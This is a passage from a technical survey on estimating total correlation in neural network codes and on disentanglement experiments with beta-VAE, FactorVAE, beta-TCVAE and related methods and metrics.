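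To estimate the complexity of a trained network, Yang and colleagues predict each block of training labels with a network trained only on the earlier blocks. They add up the message lengths that these predictions imply and subtract the length under the final network. Computing this difference requires no weight noise or held-out data, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.9 or higher. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) returns to corrupted labels but measures memorisation by how much information the network's predictions carry about the corrupted labels once the true classes are known. On the training set this is an exact sum over recorded predictions, so it has no counterpart to the infinite constant C.

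## How total correlation is estimated from samples

The bottleneck penalty limits total correlation without measuring it. Checking how dependent the dimensions of a trained code are, or penalising that dependence with a separate weight, requires an estimate of TC(z) itself. Estimating it is difficult for two main reasons.

One difficulty is the size of the data set. For a training set of N inputs, the code distribution is a mixture with one component per input, p(z) = (1/N) Σₙ p(z|xₙ). Kim and Mnih note that every evaluation of p(z) therefore requires a pass through all the data. The dSprites set contains 737,280 images, so averaging log p(z) over one code per image would take about 5.4 × 10¹¹ evaluations of the encoder's density, far too many to repeat at each training step.

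The other difficulty arises when only samples are available, because the encoder's density is unknown or the code has no noise. The number of samples needed then grows very quickly with the number of components. Suppose ten components are independent and uniform, and we sort each into ten bins. There are ten billion combinations of bins, so nearly all of 737,280 codes land in a combination of their own. The estimated joint entropy is therefore about ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats, while the ten marginal entropies correctly add up to 23.0. The estimated total correlation is the difference, 9.5 nats, although the true value is zero.

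### Fitting a Gaussian

The method that needs the least computation treats the code as jointly Gaussian. The estimate is then −½ ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix of a sample of codes. Achille and Soatto used this method in *Information Dropout* for the last layer of an image classifier with softplus activations. The logarithms of these activations were roughly Gaussian, so they applied the formula to the logarithms, which have the same total correlation as the activations. The paper prints the formula without the factor ½. If their code did the same, their values are twice as large as they should be, although the trend they plotted against β is unaffected.

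The formula uses only covariance, so it misses the dependence in the tilted square. Replacing each component by its rank and mapping the ranks to a Gaussian distribution makes the formula a lower bound on total correlation, but the bound is still zero for the tilted square.

Finite samples also cause an error in the opposite direction. Sample correlations are never exactly zero, so m codes with n independent Gaussian components give an average estimate of about n(n − 1)/(4m) nats. With 256 components and 10,000 codes, this is about 1.6 nats. With fewer codes than components, the determinant is zero and the estimate is infinite.

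DIP-VAE, a variational autoencoder by Abhishek Kumar and co-authors, penalises covariance directly. As Kim and Mnih set it out, the added penalty is

λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²,

where C is a covariance matrix and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first version of the method uses the covariance of the mean code, and the second uses that of the sampled code. The two matrices differ by the average covariance of the noise, which is diagonal if the noise is independent across components. Both versions therefore penalise the same off-diagonal entries and differ only in which code should have unit variance.

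When the variances are 1 and the correlations are weak, −½ ln det R is close to a quarter of Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ². The off-diagonal penalty is then nearly proportional to the Gaussian estimate of total correlation, and neither measures dependence beyond covariance. The penalty is useful because a covariance matrix is easy to compute and differentiate, with no second network to train.

### Densities from a minibatch

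If the encoder's density is known, one can estimate p(z) from a minibatch, the M inputs used in a single training step. Kim and Mnih first tried drawing a code z from the whole data set and averaging p(z|xⱼ) over a separate batch of inputs. This failed because the encoder's noise shrinks during training, so the Gaussians for different inputs hardly overlap when z has several dimensions. A typical z lies far in the tails of every Gaussian in the batch, so the estimate of log p(z) is a large negative number. The estimated marginals are more stable because the Gaussians overlap more in one dimension. Even with 10,000 inputs in the batch, the estimated total correlation was negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

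Chen and colleagues avoid this by making sure that the batch contains the input that produced the code. For a code zᵢ drawn from the encoding of xᵢ, their *minibatch-weighted sampling* uses

log p(zᵢ) ≈ log [ (1/NM) Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ],

where j runs over the whole batch, including i. They estimate each marginal in the same way, with p(zᵢₖ|xⱼ) for component k in place of the joint density.

The error depends on how much the encodings overlap. If they do not overlap, only the term j = i matters. The true density is then p(zᵢ|xᵢ)/N and the estimate is p(zᵢ|xᵢ)/(NM), so the estimated log density is too low by ln M. If every input has the same encoding, the true density is p(zᵢ|xᵢ). The M equal terms add up to M p(zᵢ|xᵢ), which gives an estimate of p(zᵢ|xᵢ)/N, so the estimated log density is too low by ln N.

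These errors do not cancel in the total correlation, which subtracts n marginal terms from one joint term. If the encodings are separate even within each component, the estimate is too high by (n − 1) ln M. If they are separate jointly but overlap heavily in each component, the excess approaches n ln N − ln M. With ten components and batches of 64 from the dSprites dataset, that limit is about 131 nats. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as minimising a lower bound on total correlation. This is true of the joint term, but the marginal terms are subtracted, so underestimating them can push the total far above the true value.

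The method is more useful for training than one would expect from these numbers, because the factor 1/(NM) does not affect the gradient. Without it, the formula gives the total correlation of the batch, as if those M inputs were the entire data set. This is still an imperfect target, because in a batch of 64 inputs with very precise codes, any single component is enough to identify the input and so to predict all the others. By the redundancy formula, the batch has a total correlation of (n − 1) ln 64, or 37 nats for ten components, even if the components are independent over the full data set. The encoder can reduce this by making each component noisier, which loses information about the input.

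This may be why the method has had mixed results. Kim and Mnih tried drawing the codes from the batch itself and found a trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement similar to that of the β-VAE, while Chen and colleagues found an improvement. Chen and colleagues used large batches to limit the bias, but in a test on synthetic faces with β = 6, smaller batches also worked.

Their appendix gives a second estimator, *minibatch stratified sampling*, which removes most of the systematic error. It gives the input that produced the code its true weight of 1/N and divides the remaining (N − 1)/N among M other inputs, drawn without replacement. Averaged over batches, this estimate equals p(z) exactly. The table shows the error in the estimated log density for the two extreme cases, with N = 737,280 and M = 64.

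| Estimate of log p(z) | No overlap between encodings | All encodings identical |
|---|---|---|
| Plain batch average, own input included | 9.4 nats too high | exact |
| Minibatch-weighted sampling | 4.2 nats too low | 13.5 nats too low |
| Minibatch stratified sampling | exact | exact |

Between these extremes, the stratified estimate of the log density is still too low on average, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The error can be large. If each encoding coincides with 1,000 others and is separate from the rest, more than nine batches in ten contain none of the 1,000, and each of those batches gives a log density 6.9 nats too low. The log densities of the marginals are underestimated less because the marginals overlap with more inputs, so the estimated total correlation is also too low. The bias vanishes as M approaches N. In preliminary experiments,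 Chen and colleagues found that models trained with the two estimators performed similarly.

### Shuffled codes and a classifier

Instead of computing densities, Kim and Mnih train a classifier to compare real codes with shuffled ones. Their FactorVAE repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and sample a code for each. These codes follow p(z).
2. Update the encoder and decoder to lower the VAE loss plus γ times the classifier's current estimate of total correlation.
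3. Sample codes for a second batch and shuffle each component separately across that batch. The shuffled codes approximately follow the product of the marginals.
4. Update the classifier, which outputs a probability D(z) that a code is real, to separate the real codes from the shuffled ones.

The estimate uses the *density-ratio trick*. If real and shuffled codes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the best possible classifier is D(z) = p(z)/[p(z) + ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ)]. D/(1 − D) therefore equals p(z)/∏ᵢ p(zᵢ), and the average of log[D/(1 − D)] over real codes is the total correlation. The classifier had six layers of 1,000 units, and batches of 64 were enough for stable training with ten components. Shuffling a batch this small is slightly inexact because any two components of a shuffled code have a 1 in 64 chance of coming from the same original.

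Kim and Mnih also measured the true total correlation on dSprites and found that the classifier consistently underestimated it. One reason is that the classification loss barely changes with the ratio once the ratio is large. For a real code with a log ratio of 10, a classifier that outputs 8 instead of 10 adds only 0.0003 nats to the loss on that code but lowers the code's contribution to the estimate by 2 nats. The true total correlation still fell during training and was lower for larger γ, so the gradient pointed in a useful direction. Chen and colleagues allowed for the underestimate when they compared their method with FactorVAE by trying weights of up to 80 and training FactorVAE for twice as many steps.

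An imperfect classifier does not guarantee an underestimate. One that has memorised its training codes can output extreme probabilities and make the average too high. Poole and colleagues show how to turn any estimate of a density ratio into a valid lower bound. For total correlation, with T = log[D/(1 − D)], the bound is

TC(z) ≥ 1 + E[T] − E_shuffled[e^T].

For the ideal classifier, the last average equals 1 and the formula reduces to E[T]. An overconfident classifier makes that average large, which lowers the estimate. The averages should be computed on codes that the classifier did not see in training.

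### Sums of mutual information

Since total correlation is a sum of mutual informations, any estimator for two variables can be extended to many. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, compare two ways of doing this. One follows the chain rule, adding one component at a time along a line. The other splits the code repeatedly into halves, like a tree. For four components, the tree gives

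TC(z) = I(z₁;z₂) + I(z₃;z₄) + I(z₁,z₂;z₃,z₄).

Both identities are exact, and for n components both have n − 1 terms. All the error comes from estimating the terms.

Cheng and colleagues tested four estimators on four-dimensional Gaussians with true total correlations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats, training on 4,000 batches of 64 samples at each level. Three of them, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, train a network to score real pairs above mismatched ones. All three stayed below the true value and did better with the tree decomposition, whose terms compare blocks of similar size. The fourth, CLUB, stayed above the true value and did better with the line decomposition. CLUB has to predict one block from the other, and in the line decomposition the predicted block is always a single component. CLUB is an upper bound if it uses the true conditional distribution, but in practice a network has to learn that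 distribution. The bound can then fail, because a network that ignored its input would give an estimate of zero.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, extend MINE to several variables at once, without splitting the total into pairs:

TC(z) ≥ E[T(z)] − log E_shuffled[e^T(z)],

where T can be any function for which both averages are finite. They want to *increase* total correlation, among the features of different kinds of data (such as sound and video) and the class label. A lower bound suits this purpose, because the true value is at least as high as whatever the bound reaches. Someone who wants independent components has the opposite problem, since lowering a lower bound may only widen the gap beneath the true value.

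### Ceilings on lower bounds

Poole and colleagues explain why each type of lower bound works poorly when there is a lot of information to measure. InfoNCE compares the score of a real pair with the average score over K candidates, including the real pair. This ratio can't exceed K, so the estimate can't exceed ln K, which is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64. In the simulations with four components, the estimates of the three terms could add up to at most 12.5 nats, and any term above 4.16 nats would be underestimated even if the total was below 12.5.

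NWJ has no such cap, but its estimates vary widely from batch to batch. Suppose every component is an exact copy of the same fair bit, with enough copies for a total correlation of 10 nats. All the bits in a shuffled code match about once in 22,000 draws. With the ideal network, the exponential term is about 22,000 on those draws and zero otherwise. Its expected value is 1, but its average over a batch of 64 is nearly always zero. At 20 nats, a match occurs about once in 485 million draws.

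MINE subtracts the logarithm of a batch average. This logarithm is too low on average, which biases the estimate upwards, while an imperfect network biases it downwards. Poole and colleagues therefore say that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, although Cheng and colleagues call it a lower bound and it stayed below the true value in their simulations. Poole and colleagues also propose a hybrid of InfoNCE and NWJ whose estimate is capped at ln(K/α), where K is the batch size. A smaller α raises both the cap and the variance. On their harder test, with a nonlinear relationship and batches of 64, α = 0.01 gave the best estimates, with a cap of 8.8 nats.

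Better networks cannot entirely remove the difficulty, because a method that treats N shuffled codes as draws from an unknown distribution cannot certify a total correlation above ln N with high confidence. For a million shuffled codes, this limit is 13.8 nats. The limit arises because the unknown distribution could be a mixture that produces a real code with probability 1/N. About 37% of the time, N draws from this mixture would include no real code and look just like ordinary shuffled codes. But the mixture's density is everywhere at least p(z)/N, so the divergence from p(z) to the mixture is at most ln N. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved limits of this kind for mutual information.

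Total correlation is easier to estimate when the encoder's density is known, not just samples from it. For encoders with independent noise, Poole and colleagues obtain an upper bound from the redundancy formula, TC(z) = Σᵢ I(x;zᵢ) − I(x;z), by replacing each term of the sum with an upper bound and the joint information with a lower bound. Using each component's bottleneck penalty as its upper bound gives TC(z) ≤ R − I(x;z) again, but with a computable estimate of I(x;z). Another upper bound compares each code's density given its own input with its average density given the other inputs in the batch, and needs no prior. If InfoNCE is the lower bound on I(x;z), the result is loose for informative codes, because InfoNCE cannot exceed the log of the batch size. A code that identifies every dSprites image carries 13.5 nats, so with batches of 64 the upper bound on total correlation is at least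 9.3 nats too high.

### Entropy from a similarity matrix

Li and colleagues use an estimator that requires neither a density nor a second network. For one component and a batch of N codes, they fill an N × N matrix with the similarity of each pair of values, using a Gaussian function of their difference. They divide the matrix by its trace, so that its eigenvalues λₙ add up to 1, and compute

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σₙ λₙ^α.

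If all the values are the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If all are far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log₂ N. The formula roughly measures how many distinguishable values the batch contains. To estimate the joint entropy, Li and colleagues multiply the components' matrices entry by entry, so two codes count as similar only if they are similar in every component. The estimate of total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. Every step is differentiable, so the estimate can be used directly as a training loss.

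The estimate depends on the order α, the width of the Gaussian and the scale of each component, none of which affects the true total correlation. Li and colleagues set α to 0.75 and the width to 0.1584. The formula takes the form of Shannon's entropy, on which total correlation is based, only as α approaches 1. Stretching a component makes its values easier to distinguish and raises its estimated entropy. A whitening layer, which gives every component unit variance, limits this problem.

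The cap of log₂ N creates another bias. Suppose three independent components each have an estimated entropy of 5 bits in a batch of 1,024 codes. The joint entropy should be 15 bits but can't exceed 10, so the estimated total correlation is at least 5 bits when it should be zero. The estimate does stay finite for noiseless codes, even when one component copies another and the true total correlation is infinite. In that case, the width of the Gaussian limits the precision.

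### Activations that are exactly zero

A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for many inputs, so its values have no ordinary density and its differential entropy is undefined. Achille and Soatto took logarithms of softplus units, but this is impossible for ReLU units because zero has no logarithm. Multiplicative noise leaves the zeros unchanged. For the bottleneck penalty, Achille and Soatto use a prior that assigns probability q₀ to exactly zero, so an inactive unit adds −log q₀ to the penalty.

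Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Rectified LpJEPA*, with a method that trains image networks without labels. The method makes the codes of two altered views of an image similar, while matching the distribution of codes to a product of rectified distributions. In one setting, only about 1% of the codes' entries were non-zero.

They use a definition of entropy by Alfréd Rényi. Sort the values of a unit into bins of width ε. If the unit is positive with probability π, the entropy of the binned values is approximately

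π ln(1/ε) + H(on or off) + π h(positive values),

where h is the differential entropy of the positive values. The factor π in the first term is the *information dimension*, which would be 1 for an ordinary continuous variable. The other two terms are the entropy that remains after removing the part that grows as the bins shrink. For a standard Gaussian passed through a ReLU, π is ½ and the remaining entropy is 0.693 + 0.363, or 1.056 nats.

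Kuang and colleagues show that total correlation still equals the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy under this definition. The growing terms cancel if the information dimension of the whole code equals the sum of its units' information dimensions, which is true when the units that are on have a joint density. If one unit exactly copies another, the equality fails and the total correlation is infinite, as it is without the ReLU.

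Much of the dependence in a sparse code may lie in which units are on together. If two units always switch on and off together, are each on half the time, and take independent half-Gaussian values when on, their total correlation is ln 2 (0.693 nats), all of it due to the switching. The units have a correlation of 0.47, so the Gaussian formula gives only 0.123 nats. A classifier that distinguishes real codes from shuffled ones can handle this case without special treatment, because the ratio of their probabilities exists even when their densities do not.

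Kuang and colleagues, citing McAllester and Stratos, considered total correlation intractable for their high-dimensional codes, so they report the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion instead. The criterion compares the similarity matrices of two components and, with a suitable similarity function, is zero only if they are independent. It detects nonlinear dependence that a covariance penalty misses, but they apply it to pairs, so it would give zero for the three XOR bits. They also report the sum of the marginal entropies as an upper bound on the joint entropy, and expect the bound to be tighter for codes with low pairwise dependence. This expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold, because the gap in the bound is the total correlation, which can be positive even when every pair is independent.

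### Uses of a reported value

An estimate of total correlation used as a training signal only has to fall when dependence falls. Constant errors do no harm, and the FactorVAE classifier was useful even though it underestimated total correlation. But the encoder may learn to lower the estimate without reducing dependence, such as by blurring its components or leaving dependence that a weak classifier can't detect. A separate measurement after training can detect this.

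Estimates of total correlation can be used to rank models only if the estimation errors are similar for every model. The models should share the same data, number of components and batch size, but this may not be enough. Raising β in a β-VAE usually makes the encodings noisier, so they overlap more. This moves the error of minibatch-weighted sampling in the joint term from ln M towards ln N, where M is the batch size and N is the dataset size. The errors in the marginal terms change as well, so two models with the same true total correlation can have different estimates. The Gaussian formula measures only linear dependence, so a model that turns linear dependence into nonlinear dependence will appear to have improved.

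Reporting total correlation as an absolute amount is the most demanding use of an estimate. With a known noisy encoder and a finite training set, the most reliable approach is to evaluate the full mixture after training, for a random sample of codes. For dSprites, 10,000 codes take about 7.4 billion evaluations of the joint density, which is practical once but not at every training step. If the log ratio varies between codes with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error is 0.02 nats. The result describes the sampled code on the training set, and it can exceed the value for the whole population of inputs if the encodings are so narrow that those of the 737,280 images rarely overlap even within a single component. A noiseless code has no such mixture to evaluate, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the estimator, its settings and a test on data with a known total correlation.

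## Experiments that raise the penalty

A network can lower the bottleneck penalty by discarding information or by matching the prior more closely, without making its components any less dependent. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a heavier penalty reduces dependence in practice. Researchers usually train the same network several times, changing only the weight on the whole penalty or on total correlation alone.

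### A classifier with adjustable noise

Achille and Soatto ran an early experiment of this kind in *Information Dropout*. Their noise layer multiplies each activation f(x) by a random factor ε, so that z = εf(x). The logarithm of ε is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α(x), which the network computes for each unit and each input. A unit can therefore be precise for images where precision matters and noisy for the rest. The penalty grows as α(x) shrinks, which discourages precision. Ordinary dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, is the special case in which ε takes only two values. Achille and Soatto capped α(x) at 0.7, where the variance of ε is about 1, because networks with too much noise generalised poorly.

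The experiment used a convolutional network called All-CNN-32, trained on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of its usual filters. The total correlation of its final layer was estimated from the covariance of the log-activations. Taking logarithms leaves the total correlation unchanged, and the logarithm always exists because the softplus function ln(1 + eᵘ) is positive for every u. The estimate uses the formula for Gaussian variables, which suits the log-activations. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's input u and makes it roughly Gaussian, and when u is negative, softplus is close to eᵘ, so its logarithm is close to u. Taking logarithms also turns the multiplicative noise into additive noise: ln z = ln f(x) + ln ε.

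The estimated total correlation fell as β rose. Test error also fell at first, which Achille and Soatto attribute to less overfitting, but it rose sharply once the noise blocked information that the classifier needed. Test error was therefore lowest at an intermediate β, although the components were closer to independent at higher β.

The bound on total correlation probably explains little of this. Achille and Soatto divide the penalty by the number of training images, 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so their β = 1 corresponds to a weight of 1/50,000 per image. A penalty of 1,000 nats then adds only 0.02 nats to the loss, yet would allow a great deal of dependence.

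A simpler explanation is that a larger β adds more noise, and independent noise hides dependence. Suppose two units have log-activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, which gives a total correlation of 0.83 nats. Adding the maximum noise to each lowers the correlation to 0.60 and the total correlation to 0.23 nats, although the underlying activations are as dependent as before. Measuring the noiseless activations as well would separate this effect from a real change in what the units compute. CIFAR-10 also has no list of underlying factors, so the experiment could test whether the components became less dependent but not whether each followed a separate property of the image.

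Achille and Soatto give more direct evidence that a heavier penalty removes irrelevant information. They pasted MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 images, trained a network to classify the CIFAR-10 image, and then trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's code. As β rose, the second network got worse at reading the digit while the first got better at classifying the image. This result supports the claim about invariance, which concerns how much information the code keeps about the input and does not require the code's components to be independent.

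### The β-VAE and the original score

Most later experiments used autoencoders trained on synthetic images, where the factors are known. Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2016 and found that codes separated the factors better when β was above 1. Reconstruction got worse, however, because a heavier penalty also removes information about the input. Kim and Mnih point out that if too much information is lost, no method can recover the factors from the code, so separation should be best at some intermediate β. In their runs on dSprites, the best value was 4.

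Higgins and colleagues also proposed a score for separation. They fix one factor, such as size, and draw pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. For each component, they average the absolute difference between the two mean codes. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed. If one component depends only on size, its average difference is zero whenever size is fixed.

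A high score is too easy to get. The classifier can identify a missing factor by elimination, as it did with the β-VAE that ignored orientation. It can also succeed when each factor corresponds to a combination of components instead of a single one. Kim and Mnih also found that the score kept rising as they trained the classifier for longer.

### The FactorVAE metric and the mutual information gap

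Kim and Mnih's replacement, usually called the FactorVAE metric, works as follows:

1. Remove any component whose distribution is the same for every input.
2. Fix one factor and draw a batch of images (100 in their experiments) in which all the other factors vary.
3. Divide each component by its standard deviation over the whole data set and compute its variance within the batch.
4. Record which component has the lowest variance, together with the factor that was fixed.
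5. After 800 such batches, assign each component to the factor it accompanied most often. The score is the share of batches that this rule classifies correctly.

With five factors, guessing gives a score of 0.2. A missing factor now lowers the score because no component has reliably low variance when that factor is fixed.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG, which needs no classifier. For each factor v, they compute the mutual information I(zᵢ;v) between v and each component zᵢ. They subtract the second-highest value from the highest, divide by the entropy H(v), and average over factors. The result lies between 0 and 1. A factor adds little to the score if no component contains much information about it, or if the two most informative components contain equal amounts.

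The FactorVAE metric and the MIG can differ sharply. Suppose that horizontal and vertical position are the only factors, with 32 values each, and that the encoder's noise is about half a percent of the range. A code with one component for each direction scores almost 1 on both measures. Rotating the code by 30 degrees makes each component mix the two directions. When horizontal position is fixed, the first component has a third of the variance of the second, so the FactorVAE metric still gives 1. But the first component's mutual information with horizontal position exceeds the second's by only ln(cot 30°), or 0.55 nats, out of a possible 3.47, so the MIG is about 0.16.

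The original score also differs from the MIG. Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs and picked the one on which the two scores differed most. It ranked above 75% of the models on the original score but above only 26% on the MIG. When they inspected its code, they found that it isolated only scale. Its position components were mixed, and two components both recorded rotation, in opposite directions. Kim and Mnih found a correlation of 0.40 between the original score and their own metric.

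The MIG has its own defect on dSprites, where an oval looks the same after half a turn and a square looks the same after a quarter turn. If those images were exactly identical, an image would leave on average 0.69 of the 3.69 nats of rotation undetermined, so no code could get more than 81% of the maximum score for rotation.

### More weight on total correlation alone

In 2018, Kim and Mnih (FactorVAE) and Chen and colleagues (β-TCVAE) independently tested a heavier penalty on total correlation while leaving the penalty on information about the input unchanged.

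Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE and β-VAE at the same reconstruction error, because a code that carries no information can also look independent. On dSprites, at an error of about 45, FactorVAE with γ = 40 averaged 0.82 on their metric over ten random initialisations, against 0.73 for the best β-VAE. The best single runs scored 0.889 for FactorVAE and 0.814 for β-VAE. Both methods found position and scale but had trouble with orientation, and neither captured shape reliably. On 3D Shapes, a set of coloured objects in a simple room, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). The best runs of both methods scored 1.00, although many others confused shape with scale.

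Better separation sometimes came with a worse generative model. For the best-scoring models on dSprites, the estimated log-likelihood per image was −46.1 for the β-VAE and −51.9 for FactorVAE, compared with −43.3 for an ordinary VAE. FactorVAE may have done worse because its extra weight does not push the components to match the prior. Kim and Mnih found that its marginals differed clearly from the standard Gaussian. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE did better than the β-VAE, with −3,520 compared with −3,534.

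Chen and colleagues tested β-TCVAE on dSprites and on 3D Faces, a set of synthetic faces varying in azimuth, elevation and lighting. They left shape in dSprites and identity in 3D Faces out of the score. The β-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG, and as β rose it balanced generative quality and separation better than the β-VAE did. The best single runs on dSprites were close, at 0.53 for β-TCVAE and 0.50 for the β-VAE. The two models differed more in how often training succeeded, though even with β-TCVAE about half of the runs could score poorly.

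The two groups disagree about whether FactorVAE does better than the β-VAE. Chen and colleagues found that it did worse on dSprites with fully connected networks, even with higher penalty weights and longer training. Kim and Mnih found that it did better with convolutional networks. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have the same ideal loss, so the difference must come from training, perhaps because the classifier estimated total correlation poorly with the fully connected networks.

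### Which part of the penalty matters

Both groups also changed the weights on the other parts of the penalty. The table lists each loss's weights on the three parts and gives the results, in words where the papers show only curves.

| Loss | Input information | Total correlation | Prior mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | β | β | Comparison case |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | Higher median MIG than β-VAE |
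| β-TCVAE without the information term | 0 | β | 1 | No significant change from β-TCVAE |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | 0.82, against 0.73 for β-VAE |
| FactorVAE with extra weight on mismatch | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 + γ | Somewhat below FactorVAE |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0 | γ | γ | Somewhat below FactorVAE |

The adversarial autoencoder, an earlier method, pushes the code distribution towards the prior but does not penalise the input information. Kim and Mnih added the weight γ for their comparison. Chen and colleagues also let each component learn its own prior, which has much the same effect as dropping the mismatch term, but saw no significant improvement.

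The rows support Chen and colleagues' view that, of the three weights, the one on total correlation is the most useful to raise. They give weaker evidence about the weight on the input information. Chen and colleagues describe the run without the input-information term as preliminary and expect the best weight for it to depend on the data. That run also lowers the weight from 1 to 0, whereas the β-VAE changes it from 1 to β. Measuring the harm from raising it requires comparing the β-VAE with the methods that leave it at 1.

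All of these autoencoders except possibly the adversarial one also have independent noise in each component. Rolínek and colleagues found that the β-VAE lost most of its advantage when the encoder could produce correlated noise. The experiments in the table therefore show the effect of extra weight on total correlation in a network already biased toward certain axes. They don't show that independence alone would determine those axes, and the impossibility theorem gives a reason to doubt that it would.

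### Total correlation and the gap

Chen and colleagues also looked for a direct relationship between total correlation and the MIG. For each value of β, they averaged both quantities over 40 random initialisations. On dSprites and 3D Faces, the two averages had a strong negative correlation for β-TCVAE and a weaker one for the β-VAE. At the same total correlation, β-TCVAE generally had the higher MIG.

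The loss of information explains the weaker relationship between total correlation and the MIG. At high β, the β-VAE lowers its total correlation partly by making some latent components carry no information about the input, and those components cannot raise the MIG.

Each point in the plot averages 40 runs with the same β, so the plot shows only that changing β tends to change both total correlation and the MIG. The averages could fall exactly on a line even if the two quantities were unrelated among runs with the same β. The plot therefore doesn't show whether someone who has trained ten models with one setting can use total correlation to pick the best.

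The datasets also suit the method because their factors are exactly independent in the training set. dSprites contains one image of every combination of three shapes, six scales, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, and the 480,000 images of 3D Shapes also form a complete grid. A code that gave each factor its own component would therefore have zero total correlation. Lowering total correlation cannot conflict with finding the factors here, as it would if large objects appeared mostly on the left.

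When photographs have no known factors, researchers usually test a model by varying one component, decoding the result and looking at the images. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, Chen and colleagues report 15 attributes that β-TCVAE found without labels, including baldness, face width and skin colour. Some attributes share a component, such as one that adds glasses when moved in one direction and a moustache when moved in the other. Smiles and shadows share another component in the same way. Penalising total correlation does not favour splitting such components.

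### Predicting each component from the rest

Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, argued that these methods are unreliable because they have to model the joint distribution of the whole code. In a test on Gaussian data, their classifier-based density estimate worked for up to about eight dimensions but failed beyond that. It still worked for the distribution of one variable given many others, so they built their penalty from these conditional distributions.

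The Gaussian channel autoencoder of Yeats and colleagues keeps each component between −3 and 3 and adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.2, a component can carry roughly 2 nats, so ten can carry about 20, more than the 13.5 nats needed to identify a dSprites image. For each component, a small network estimates that component's distribution given the other nine. The penalty is built from Σᵢ I(zᵢ; all the other components), which equals total correlation plus dual total correlation. Yeats and colleagues apply the gradient of each term only to the components used as predictors, so the penalty's gradient is that of dual total correlation alone.

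With the penalty and σ at 0.2 or 0.3, the MIG on dSprites rose from about 0.03 to about 0.35, and the FactorVAE metric rose from about 0.47 to 0.6. In one respect this is cleaner evidence than the VAE experiments, because the noise cannot favour particular axes as a VAE's adjustable noise does. It has the same size in every component, so its distribution is the same after any rotation, and the version without the penalty had the same noise.

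Here too, the penalty combined pressure towards independence with a second, unrelated preference. Yeats and colleagues multiply each term by the entropy power of its component, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian. When they trained on the unweighted sum instead, the components became more independent, but their variances kept fluctuating during training. Yeats and colleagues credit the weighting with helping the components align stably with the factors.

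The logarithm of the summed information had a correlation of −0.82 with the MIG, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using this logarithm to recognise good models when the factors are unknown. The correlation pools runs with different settings on dSprites and a set of 360 simulated waveforms, so, like Chen and colleagues' averages, it could partly reflect the settings affecting both quantities.

They also doubled the number of components from 10 to 20. Their method scored about the same as before, while FactorVAE did worse on every measure. FactorVAE regained most of the drop in its scores with a penalty weight above the best value for 10 components, so part of the problem was tuning. The new method has two drawbacks: it needs one extra network per component, and training is sensitive to those networks' learning rates.

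### Making each component more informative

The α-TCVAE of Meo and colleagues (2024) does not add weight to total correlation, despite its name. Raising α lowers the weight on the ordinary bottleneck penalty. With ten components and α = 0.25, that weight is 0.77, and a second penalty has a weight of 0.26. The second penalty compares the encoder's distribution with a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted average of the means of all the components. As Meo and colleagues define it, this Gaussian has the same mean in every direction, so the penalty pulls the components towards a shared value for each input, which by itself would make them more dependent.

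Meo and colleagues compared six kinds of VAE on five data sets. Their measures included DCI, which uses trained predictors of the factors to check whether each component matters for only one factor, and single-neuron classification, which tests how well individual components identify factors. The α-TCVAE matched or beat the other methods on both, with its largest advantage on MPI3D-Real, a set of photographs of objects on a robot arm. This gain is not evidence that lower total correlation helps, because the α-TCVAE's loss does not raise the weight on total correlation.

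The β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE did not score significantly better than an ordinary VAE on single-neuron classification, either on MPI3D-Real or on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. On DCI, all three scored much higher than the ordinary VAE, but Meo and colleagues suspect that DCI sometimes overstates separation. Whether the 2018 methods work on photographs therefore depends on the score used, even when the photographs come from a controlled set-up with known factors.

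On CelebA, which was harder still, Meo and colleagues used codes with 48 components, and every model scored zero on single-neuron classification. They conclude that no model disentangled the data set, and also that the available scores are unreliable for codes of this size. Chen and colleagues' examples of baldness and face width are compatible with this result, because a code can have a few convincing components without being separated as a whole.

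### Dependence within groups

A factor such as rotation may need more than one component. A full turn ends where it began, so a single component that records the angle from 0 to 360 degrees has to jump at the end of the turn, which is difficult for a smooth network. Two components that trace a circle avoid the jump, but they are strongly dependent, since the value of one leaves only two possibilities for the other. If the noise is 1% of the circle's radius, their total correlation is roughly 2.3 nats, even though their covariance is zero. A heavy penalty on total correlation therefore discourages this natural code.

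Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, divide the components into groups of equal size and penalise only the dependence between groups. With 12 components, the groups can have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 members, and groups of one make the method equivalent to the β-TCVAE. They trained over 100,000 models on five data sets, varying the group size, network size and β.

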